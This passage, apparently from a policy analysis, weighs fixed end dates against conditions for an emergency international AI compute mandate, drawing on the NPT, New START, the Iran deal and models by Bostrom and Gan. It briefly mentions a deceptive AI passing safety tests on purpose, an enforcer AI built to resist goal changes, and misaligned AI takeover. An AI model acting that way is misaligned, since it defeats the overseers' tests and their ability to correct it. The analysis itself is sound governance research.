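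Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible or that the United States will obtain it, because partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. States already living under a working AI enforcer could no longer have those doubts, so they would need evidence that the holder will be unable to stay.

### Making the date hard to break

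Fearon observed that a rising state may gain by giving away some of its new strength, because this removes other states' reason to attack it. For a mandate holder, that would mean giving the restrained states control over something it needs.

The most obvious collateral for the enforcer to offer is its chips. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction where it has little control, and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the country broke its promise. This works better than depositing money to be repaid on a fixed date, since a government could wait for the repayment and break its promise the next day. If the enforcer ran on chips spread across the restrained states, those states could shut it down when its mandate ended in year 10, but they could also do so in year 3. A host that seized working chips could also train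 AI on them.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) illustrates how much this could matter. In his model, a country six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up in secret, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The numbers describe a scenario rather than real countries, but they suggest that hosts should be able to disable the chips but not use them.

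Another option is to make the enforcer depend on renewed consent. Finke mentions schemes in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. Restrained states could likewise hold keys to the enforcer. Suppose there are 12 such states and the enforcer stops unless eight renew its authorisation each year. Five refusals would end the mandate, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel, and any state whose renewal was needed could demand concessions in return. If only two renewals were needed, such disputes would be much less likely to stop the enforcer, but the holder could keep it running by bribing or threatening two governments.

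The holder could also dismantle the enforcer on a schedule, for example by destroying a fifth of its hardware under inspection each year from year 6. The restrained states would see real power disappear well before the deadline. But enforcement would weaken as evasion became easier. In Gan's example, where compute keeps growing during the pause, the time a country needs to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to 5.7 within two years, so monitoring has to become stronger as the pause goes on. Inspectors would also have to make sure the holder wasn't building a replacement elsewhere. Patell and Guest think ruling out unknown AI systems might require invasive tracking of computing power throughout the country.

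AI might eventually make such promises easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI could let countries make binding commitments, and a holder might build an enforcer that switches itself off in year 10 and refuses to help create a successor. Patell and Guest warn that nobody can yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and that preserving the refusal through many generations of AI would be harder still. Preserving it would also be dangerous, because people may need to change an AI's goals to correct its mistakes. If everyone agreed in year 9 that lifting the cap would be catastrophic, they might be unable to stop the enforcer from shutting down. An override would solve this, but a sufficiently powerful holder could use it to stay past year 10.

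### Who would the date fail to reassure?

A hostile actor can use the date to work out how long it has to wait, which isn't entirely bad. Suppose a government wants to build the banned technology and values being free to build it at 100 units. If it discounts at 5 percent, a certain lapse in year 10 is worth 61 units today, compared with 50 under the open-ended rule and nothing under a permanent one. Of the three, the fixed date therefore gives it the strongest reason to wait instead of attempting a breakout. But it can spend the ten years preparing, and if alignment is still unsolved by then, the wait will only have postponed the danger. Finke adds that everyone with a stake in the outcome can organise their lobbying around the approaching expiry.

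Some restrained states may fear the end of the mandate more than the mandate itself. A country with few chips loses little under the cap, and may expect its better-equipped neighbours to advance faster once the cap ends. Fearon's problem then reappears among the restrained states, since a country that expects to fall behind after year 10 has a reason to act in year 9.

A state that fears an AI catastrophe may prefer no end date. It faces the earlier trade-off between premature exit and overstay, except that the lapse spares it the 20 units it would lose from then on under a permanent mandate. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe outweighs that benefit if the catastrophe would mean losing more than 2,000 units. A government that considers human extinction worse than a 2,000-unit loss should prefer a permanent mandate, even if it is certain that the holder would leave on time.

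## What do arms control treaties show about fixed terms and extensions?

The commitment problem gives restrained states one reason to want an end date. Another is that governments often sign a treaty without knowing who will benefit from it. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, modelled this uncertainty in a 2001 article that appears in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007).

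### Why sign for a limited time?

In the model, two states know the total gain from a treaty but not how it will be divided in practice. In each period state 1 receives *m* + *e* + *u*₁ and state 2 receives *g* − (*m* + *e*) + *u*₂. Here *g* is the total gain, *m* is the share intended for state 1, and *e* is the treaty's unforeseen effect on the split, which is fixed once the treaty begins. The *u* terms are ordinary fluctuations, such as good and bad harvests, and change every period. Each state sees only the sum it receives, so it needs time to tell *e* from *u*.

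Suppose a treaty produces a gain of 10 units a year and both sides intend to split it equally, but one will get 8 and the other 2, and neither can predict which. Over ten years they would end up with 80 and 20. If they can see the imbalance after two years and renegotiate an equal split, they end up with 56 and 44. Each side's expected total is 50 either way, but a cautious government prefers the smaller risk and will accept the trouble of a second negotiation. If fluctuations hide the imbalance for six years, the totals are 68 and 32, so renegotiating is worth less. Koremenos therefore predicts limited terms where the split is very uncertain, and longer terms or none where the treaty's effects are hard to discern.

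This applies only partly to an emergency AI mandate. Nobody knows which states would lose most from a ten-year cap on training compute. States would find out by living under the cap, but they would learn much less about whether the danger had passed.

The model also assumes that bargaining power stays constant, so renegotiation restores the original split. If the treaty's winners grow stronger, as Koremenos points out, they will give back less of their gains, and renegotiation becomes less attractive to cautious states. A mandate holder with ten more years of superior AI would be an extreme case. States under the mandate might do better to set the terms of the holder's exit at the start than to rely on a conference in year 10.

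### How common are limited terms?

Koremenos tested her ideas on a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. The sample contains 234 agreements concluded between 1925 and 2004 (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). The typical agreement has a finite term, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her 2016 book. Just over half of the environmental agreements have one, as do more than 80 percent of the economic ones.

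In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) found that states choose finite terms more often when they are uncertain about the future and averse to risk, and less often when finite terms are burdensome. The uncertainty concerns events or effects that could change what each side gains. Koremenos's (2009) working paper, *The Continent of International Law*, describes an earlier sample of 145 agreements, in which this uncertainty was present in 66 percent of all agreements and 68 percent of security agreements. Her assistants had to infer the uncertainty from each agreement's background, so she had other people record the agreements' provisions to keep the test fair.

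A fixed-term agreement is often part of a longer relationship. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas that Brazil wanted to keep and growing African producers wanted to change. Neither group had to give way permanently, because the agreement would expire. Governments redrew the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. Koremenos argues that these short agreements committed their members more deeply than some permanent human rights treaties, which are so vague that they require little change in behaviour.

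Finite terms may also shorten the initial negotiations, which would matter in an emergency. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports that, in a random sample of international agreements, those without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate. This may be partly because states give permanent terms to the subjects that are hardest to negotiate, but the direction of the difference makes sense, since negotiators fight harder over terms they can never revisit.

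Most of these agreements are far more routine than a worldwide restriction on AI. Only 25 of the 145 in the smaller sample concern security, and many of the rest cover subjects such as tax, investment and commodities. The agreements show that asking for a finite term is normal and need not signal bad faith. Individual treaties are better evidence of whether a finite term works when the stakes are very high.

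### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, all members are supposed to share civilian nuclear technology and pursue negotiations on disarmament. Like an AI mandate, the treaty lets a few parties keep a dangerous technology while the rest give it up.

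The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty, and as late as 1967 both wanted it to last indefinitely. West Germany and Italy told them they could not accept this, and many other non-nuclear states were also wary. Koremenos finds that these states were unsure about their security, economies and standing. Countries that relied on American protection did not want to renounce the bomb for longer than their alliances might last. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, wanted assurance that the treaty would not widen the technological gap between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. Japan's nuclear industry feared that inspectors would make it shut down plants to check the fuel. Italy worried that Europe could never unite if the treaty gave France and Britain a permanent status that Germany and Italy lacked.

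Supporters of an unlimited term replied that a known end date would pressure states to get nuclear weapons by then. They also wanted a treaty that would last long enough to support further disarmament measures.

Koremenos attributes the disagreement to a difference in how much each side could lose. At worst, the nuclear-weapon states would discover that they had wasted money on their bombs, while a non-nuclear state could find itself without a bomb among neighbours who had one. The holder of an AI mandate and the states under it would face a similar imbalance, so the holder's willingness to accept a long term would be poor evidence that the term was fair.

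Italy's negotiator on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Roberto Caracciolo, objected that "it is not the lot of man, to pledge eternity". He proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of withdrawal. The American and Soviet drafters accepted an initial term but replaced the individual choice with a collective one. Under Article X(2), a conference would meet after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision required a majority of all the parties and would bind those that had voted against it.

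The article required the parties to make a decision after 25 years but did not list letting the treaty lapse among their choices, so it did not provide for fixed-date termination. It also left unclear what would happen if no option won a majority. A dissatisfied government could still withdraw under Article X(1) on three months' notice, on the same "extraordinary events" grounds that MIRI's draft treaty uses. A charter with a similar clause could accurately be described as having a 25-year term and still give the restrained states no way to end the mandate by voting.

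### The 1995 extension

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. Almost every government arrived in favour of some extension, according to interviews that Koremenos cites as evidence of learning. By then, trade in civilian nuclear technology had flourished under inspection, membership had become almost global, and Europe had integrated despite Italy's fears. The governments still disagreed about how long to extend the treaty.

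| Option | Who supported it | When the parties would decide again |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The five nuclear-weapon states, their allies and many others; Canada's draft had more than 100 sponsors | Never |
| Rolling periods of 25 years | Indonesia and ten other states, including Iran, Malaysia and Nigeria | 2020, 2045 and so on |
| One fixed period | No draft resolution at the conference | Article X(2) provided for no second decision |

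Mexico offered a draft that combined indefinite extension with disarmament commitments. Indonesia's draft was the main alternative to a permanent treaty, but it too would have continued the treaty at the end of each period unless a majority decided otherwise.

Canada's draft had enough sponsors to win a vote. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid one, because a large defeated minority would have weakened the treaty. He put together a package, building on a South African proposal for a set of disarmament principles. On 11 May the conference adopted three linked decisions without a vote:

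- a stronger review process, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings in between;
- principles and objectives, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and continued efforts to reduce arsenals;
- the indefinite extension of the treaty.

Arab governments, led by Egypt, objected to a permanent treaty while Israel remained outside it with an undeclared arsenal. To gain their support, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The conference adopted this resolution without a vote as well.

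The extension took legal effect without any further action. Everything the non-nuclear states received in exchange depended on what other governments did later.

### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

China tested a nuclear weapon four days after the extension, and in June France announced that it would resume testing. Both countries stopped testing in 1996, when the test ban treaty opened for signature, but that treaty has never entered into force. Negotiations to end the production of fissile material have not begun.

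The later review conferences produced more promises than results. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The 2005 conference agreed on nothing of substance. In 2010 members adopted a 64-point action plan and called for a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone, which did not take place. The 2015 conference failed over the same issue, and in 2022 Russia blocked the final document because of its wording on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied. The next conference was due to meet in New York in April 2026, 16 years after members had last agreed on a final document.

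The review conferences had gone little better while the 25-year deadline was still ahead. Two of the four held between 1975 and 1990 ended without an agreed final document, compared with three of the five held between 2000 and 2022. The later failures are therefore weak evidence that the group lost bargaining power by giving up the deadline.

The threat to let the treaty lapse was also awkward to use, because a non-nuclear state that helped to end the treaty would have freed its own neighbours to build bombs. Under Indonesia's plan, the next decision after 1995 would have come in 2020. The threat could have put pressure on the nuclear-weapon states before then, but the non-nuclear states could have carried it out only once in the three decades since the extension.

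Canada had argued that a permanent treaty would hold the nuclear-weapon states permanently accountable for disarmament. So far, the non-nuclear states have found no strong way to enforce that accountability. In 2017 many of them adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no state that has these weapons has signed it.

The non-nuclear states gave up some leverage by extending the NPT, though probably less than the later disappointments suggest. Their position was strongest just before the decision, but they accepted promises that others could carry out afterwards. States deciding whether to extend an AI mandate should ask for concessions that take effect before they vote, such as control over some of the enforcer's hardware. They would also need the right to vote on an extension, which the NPT's drafters gave to every member but a mandate holder might not grant.

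### New START runs out of extensions

New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a fixed term. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Under Article XIV, it would lapse after ten years unless a later agreement superseded it sooner or the parties agreed to extend it, which they could do for no more than five years.

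The United States and Russia nearly let New START expire in 2021. The first Trump administration wanted China to join the talks and Russia to freeze all its warheads, and its negotiations with Moscow ended without an extension. Joe Biden became president 16 days before the treaty was due to expire. He and Vladimir Putin quickly agreed to the full five-year extension, which took effect on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline. If the treaty had been due to expire three weeks earlier, it would probably have lapsed. A date chosen ten years ahead can fall in a week when nobody is able to make a decision, and an emergency mandate that lapses by default would run the same risk with more at stake.

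For the last three years of its term, the treaty's limits remained but most of its verification was gone. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but none for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits but stopped sharing the data American officials needed to check, and the United States then withheld its own data.

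By then the parties had used their one extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said that day that he wanted experts to work on a new and better treaty instead of extending the old one. The following week, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did. This left an informal understanding without inspections, which either side could abandon without notice.

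The cap on extensions would appeal to states under an AI mandate because it stops the holder from renewing its authority forever. But it also rules out another extension at the last deadline, even if everyone wants more time. In 2026 the two governments would have needed a new legal agreement, which usually takes longer to negotiate and approve than an extension.

An earlier lapse went more smoothly than New START's in 2026, when no successor treaty was in prospect. START, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced, expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START entered into force. The United States and Russia were already close to agreeing on the new treaty, and they said they would continue to work in the spirit of the old one.

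New START's lapse was also less dangerous than the lapse of a compute cap might be. Missile silos, submarines and bombers take years to build, and each country can count many of them by satellite. A developer with enough chips could begin a previously forbidden training run on the day a cap ended, and satellite images could not show what the chips were doing.

### Treaties that never say when they have succeeded

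Neither the NPT nor New START describes the conditions under which its restrictions would no longer be needed. This seems to be normal. Finke surveyed the termination clauses of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found no criteria for ending an agreement because it had achieved its purpose. The clauses mainly cover what happens when a member wants to leave even though the purpose has not been achieved.

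New START's provision for a superseding agreement comes closest to condition-based termination. It resembles version C of the example charter, in which the restrictions end once a successor is ready, with the United States and Russia jointly judging whether that condition was met. But the successor would have been another set of limits, so even this clause didn't test whether limits were still necessary.

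Arms control negotiators may have had no use for termination criteria. Nobody expects anthrax to become safe to stockpile, so a ban on biological weapons has no natural end point. Most supporters of an AI mandate believe that superintelligence could one day be built safely, so their restrictions could have one. The lack of precedents is therefore a weak argument against condition-based termination, though it leaves whoever drafts the condition with little to copy.

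### The Iran deal's dates and its one condition

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Finke did not survey, offers a partial precedent. The deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was formally a political agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The restrictions had different end dates, most of them counted from either "Adoption Day" (18 October 2015) or the start of implementation in January 2016.

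| Restriction | Latest end under the deal |
|---|---|
| UN limits on arms sales | October 2020 |
| UN limits on ballistic missile activity | October 2023 |
| Security Council Resolution 2231 itself | October 2025 |
| About 5,000 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent, and a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
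| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, "Transition Day" was to come eight years after Adoption Day or when the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" about Iran, whichever was earlier. The United States and the European Union were then to lift many of their remaining sanctions, and Iran was to seek ratification of a stricter inspection agreement. The broader conclusion is a formal finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. To reach it, inspectors need wide access, usually for years, and must find no sign of undeclared material.

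This clause had several advantages over "alignment is solved". The IAEA was neither Iran nor one of the states restraining it, and it had already applied the same standard to dozens of other countries. The condition could bring Transition Day forward but not delay it, so Iran had a reason to cooperate with inspectors, and an unhelpful or overcautious judge could not keep it waiting beyond eight years.

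But Transition Day would arrive after eight years even if the IAEA still had doubts. Critics considered the end dates among the deal's worst features. Barack Obama, whose government had negotiated it, acknowledged in 2015 that by years 13 to 15 Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. Trump called the expiry provisions unacceptable when he withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. The end dates made the deal tolerable for Iran, but they also helped persuade the United States, the strongest of the powers restraining it, to leave. The next government of a mandate holder could similarly decide that its predecessor had promised to give up the mandate too early.

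Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021, much closer to weapons grade. It never received the broader conclusion, so Transition Day fell on its latest possible date, 18 October 2023. The UN missile restrictions lapsed that day because the resolution ended them automatically. Britain, France, Germany and the European Union were supposed to lift their own sanctions, but refused because they said Iran had broken its commitments. American sanctions had already returned in 2018. Only the restrictions that ended automatically lapsed on schedule. An AI enforcer that stops only when its holder switches it off is more like the European sanctions, because someone has to act to end it.

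The Iran nuclear deal also made the return of sanctions the default. If a participant complained to the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach, all the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, but Russia and China could not use a veto to protect Iran from this "snapback", because blocking the resolution would let the old sanctions return. The power to use snapback would expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

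Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before they would have lost it. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran returned to talks, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium, which had become harder to trace after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed with only four votes in favour, and the sanctions returned on the 27th, New York time. The approaching deadline forced a decision the Europeans had put off for years. A mandate holder whose powers were about to expire would have a similar reason to use them.

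Iran, Russia and China called the snapback unlawful, and on 18 October 2025 they declared that Resolution 2231 and the UN restrictions had ended. The European governments and the United States replied that the resolution's end date did not apply because the old sanctions had returned. A mandate that ends on a fixed date unless something has happened first could produce the same dispute about whether it is still in force, even if everyone agrees on the date. The side that controlled the enforcer could then act on its own interpretation.

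## How can an end date be set when nobody knows how hard alignment is?

The diplomats who wrote the Iran deal could calculate how long a given number of centrifuges would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and could choose end dates with that in mind. Nobody can do the same calculation for alignment. The drafters of an emergency AI mandate face deep uncertainty, meaning they don't know how long the research will take and can't agree on how likely any given timeline is.

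### How far apart are the experts?

Most published estimates are of the chance of catastrophe, and few are of how many years of research would prevent it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) collects several. The AI Futures Project's worked example gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if companies go at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25 percent. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

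These numbers come from different questions about different periods, so they are a poor guide to how hard alignment is. A researcher who thinks solving alignment will take fifty years could still estimate a 5 percent risk if she expects superintelligence to take longer or governments to stop it.

Time estimates are rougher. MIRI's team plans for a halt of "potentially decades". Amodei argued in September 2026 that slower capability gains could add a year or two for alignment research and testing.

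Much of this disagreement is about whether AI systems can do the research themselves. Plan A's supporters hope to spend tens of billions of AI researcher-years on alignment. MIRI's team concedes that automated research might work if developers became far more cautious, but doubts it because early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need good evidence that the AIs doing the work were aligned or under control. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but points out that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

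Alignment might take two or three years if AIs can do most of the work, or most of a century if they can't. A single end date would have to suit both cases.

### What happens when the research overruns?

Suppose the drafters agree on a median of 10 years, meaning an even chance that researchers will have solved alignment by then. They also agree that the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. A lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1.2 expresses this. It gives a probability of about two thirds that the answer lies between 3 and 33 years. The chance that alignment is still unsolved after *t* years is

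1 − Φ(ln(*t*/10) / 1.2),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For year 20, the number in the outer brackets is 0.58, and a normal variable exceeds that 28 percent of the time.

| End date | Chance that it comes too early | Median further wait if alignment is unsolved | Chance that ten more years are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 50% | 12.5 years | 44% |
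| Year 20 | 28% | 16.4 years | 36% |
| Year 40 | 12% | 23.3 years | 27% |

The risk of a premature exit falls slowly as the term gets longer. The drafters would need a term of 72 years to reduce it to 5 percent and 163 years to reduce it to 1 percent, even though researchers would have finished the alignment work by year 10 in half of all cases.

The further wait grows because continued failure is evidence that alignment is hard. At the start, nobody knows whether it is easy or hard. Twenty years without a solution rule out the easy versions, and the yearly chance of success falls from about 8 percent in the first few years to 5 percent in year 20. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very long durations remain fairly likely.

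A well-understood building project is different. If its duration followed a normal distribution with a median of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5, it would have only a 2 percent chance of being unfinished at year 20. If it were still unfinished then, the median further wait would be 1.4 years. People used to such projects will tend to assume that any late project is nearly done.

Suppose a council sets each term of the mandate just long enough to give alignment research an even chance of success. If the first term is 10 years and the research keeps failing, the next three are 12.5, 17 and 23 years. An honest council would therefore ask for more time at each extension vote than at the one before, but so would a council that never meant to leave. The restrained states can't tell the two apart by the length of the request. They would need to see results, such as smaller alignment problems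 that researchers had solved since the last vote.

Short extensions don't help much either. If alignment is unsolved at year 10, a single five-year extension like New START's has only a 26 percent chance of being long enough.

The drafters could also agree on a median of ten years for solving alignment and still disagree widely about the chance that it takes much longer. With a log standard deviation of 0.5, the chance that alignment is unsolved at year 40 is 0.3 percent. With a log standard deviation of 2, it is 24 percent. Ten years of evidence wouldn't clearly settle which standard deviation is right, since both give an even chance of success by then.

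The problem may also have no solution. If the drafters give that a 10 percent chance and keep the original distribution for the other 90 percent, the chance of having no solution at year 40 rises from 12 to 21 percent. If there is still no solution by then, the chance that nobody will ever find one is nearly even. If nobody ever does, no end date would be late enough, and the cap would be permanent under version B of the example charter.

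### Bostrom's model of the best delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the benefits and costs of delay by comparing humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could prevent most such deaths.

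He counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. They have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch of superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a launch that kills everyone with probability *x* would lengthen lives on average whenever

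(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent.

A delay is worthwhile only if safety research lowers *x* fast enough. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the continuous rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that maximises expected life-years is then

(1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

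or zero if this is negative. The formula gives these delays in years:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 5% | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

A long delay is worthwhile only when alignment progress is neither very slow nor very fast, and usually only when the initial risk is high. If progress is very slow, waiting usually achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, the work is finished soon and no long delay is needed.

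The formula also bears on the choice between dates and conditions. At the best time to launch, the remaining risk is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), which doesn't depend on *p*₀. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, this is about 19 percent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die during that year and lose an 81 percent chance of a very long life, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel.

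Two people who disagree about today's risk should therefore set very different dates, from 8 months to almost 14 years away in that row of the table, but they can agree to launch when the risk falls to 19 percent. They would still have to agree on how fast the risk is falling and find a way to measure it.

### When should the pause come?

The best time for a delay may be after someone has built the dangerous system. In a later version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and then slows. Under these assumptions, the best pause typically lasts from a few months to a few years, and it can be worth hurrying to reach AGI.

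Plan A uses similar reasoning to propose a pause once AIs match the best human minds. MIRI's team would stop much earlier, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would also have to control who runs it, which is more invasive than controlling who trains new systems.

Bostrom then models a decision-maker who can respond to test results. The risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Before the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers that estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, which is impossible with a fixed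 delay.

It is generous to assume that the tests work, since a deceptive AI might pass on purpose. Bostrom adds that they are of little use unless decision-makers let the results affect their decisions. He also describes two ways in which decision-makers could postpone a launch forever. They could keep putting it off, like a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but keeps deciding to do it in a minute. Even without such procrastination, if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait another few decades.

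Competition would normally prevent such delays. Bostrom is more worried about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. An emergency mandate would create one or the other. This concern is the strongest argument for a fixed date in his work, though he doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

### Who counts in the calculation?

The short delays depend heavily on the person-affecting premise. The model treats human extinction as the early death of everyone now alive and gives no weight to the generations who would never exist. Many living people care about those generations or want humanity to continue, and a count of their own remaining years leaves that out.

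The best delay depends heavily on how much weight the model gives future generations. Suppose extinction counts as the loss of a further 14,000 life-years for each person now alive, to represent those generations, and ignore all other causes of extinction. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to about 39 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to less than 1 percent.

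Bostrom makes the premise explicit, leaves the impersonal view for later work, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He also cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they reduce the risk of extinction. He replies that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because people who want a delay for their grandchildren's sake also have parents who would benefit from haste. These replies answer the objection about families better than the one about humanity's survival.

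The harm done by delay could also change during the mandate. If medicine halved the death rate, the 9.4-year delay would become about 15 years even on the person-affecting view. Plan A's AIs are supposed to cure many diseases while they work on alignment. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, is relaxed about waiting until 2100, partly because people would probably have cured ageing by then. Drafters who choose a date at the start can't take such changes into account.

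### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Gan, an economist, models a regulator who promises to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe and to meet a deadline for each stage of AI development. Each stage can arrive at most 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. The regulator must commit to rules before learning how productive safety research is.

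The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30. Without any safety research, the final model would exceed the ceiling of about 5 percent a month by a factor of 57. Researchers therefore have to halve its danger almost six times. If every chip worked on safety and research were as productive as the scenario's central guess, this would take 17.2 months. At a productivity of *a* times that guess, it would take 17.2/*a* months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if

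17.2 / *a* ≤ 30, or *a* ≥ 0.57.

This minimum leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore describes a policy that could work, in which the company spends the first year on safety research alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of its chips for capability research instead of half, and it still uses the rest for safety research.

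This policy keeps both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. At that level it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the central scenario. Customers receive nothing until development ends in month 30. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work.

If research is less productive than the regulator assumed, the regulator can't keep both the promised end date and the promised ceiling on risk. A rule that slows development just enough to stay under the ceiling delays it by 12 months if productivity matches the central guess, 25 months if it is half that, and 52 months if it is a quarter. Rules that fix how companies divide their chips keep the same dates whatever the productivity, but the level of risk varies.

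Ending an emergency mandate on a fixed date sets the length of the delay and lets the remaining risk vary, while ending it when a condition is met tries to hold the risk to a set level and lets the delay vary. If safety research were a tenth as productive as the central guess, even the shortest possible learning time would be 172 months, or more than 14 years. A mandate that ended in year 10 could not then guarantee a set level of risk, however well its holder behaved.

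The scenario's structure applies to a mandate, but its numbers don't transfer directly because it covers months of very rapid development and a mandate might last decades. A further complication is that Gan assumes what researchers learn from weak models remains fully useful for strong ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the year-first policy needs productivity of 2.2 times the theoretical minimum instead of 1.2 times. This could be a serious problem for a halt that keeps AI well below superintelligence, since researchers would spend the whole time on systems unlike the one they eventually need to align.

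More time can also increase the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, one of Gan's rules for slowing development raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer operating each dangerous model. A strict mandate would mostly avoid this by stopping development before the dangerous models exist.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), whose result Gan summarises, show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. This result supports rules that respond to evidence, at least when someone trustworthy adjusts the limit.

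### Plan for decades, or finish within two?

MIRI's team wants governments to prepare for a long halt because alignment might require one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The draft agreement lets leaders end the halt early if they conclude that a shorter one is acceptable. The team thinks leaders would want at least several years to deal with AI's other dangers, even if alignment proved easy.

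Plan A's supporters worry more about what happens while everyone waits. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's researchers think people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives three reasons for finishing within a decade or two:

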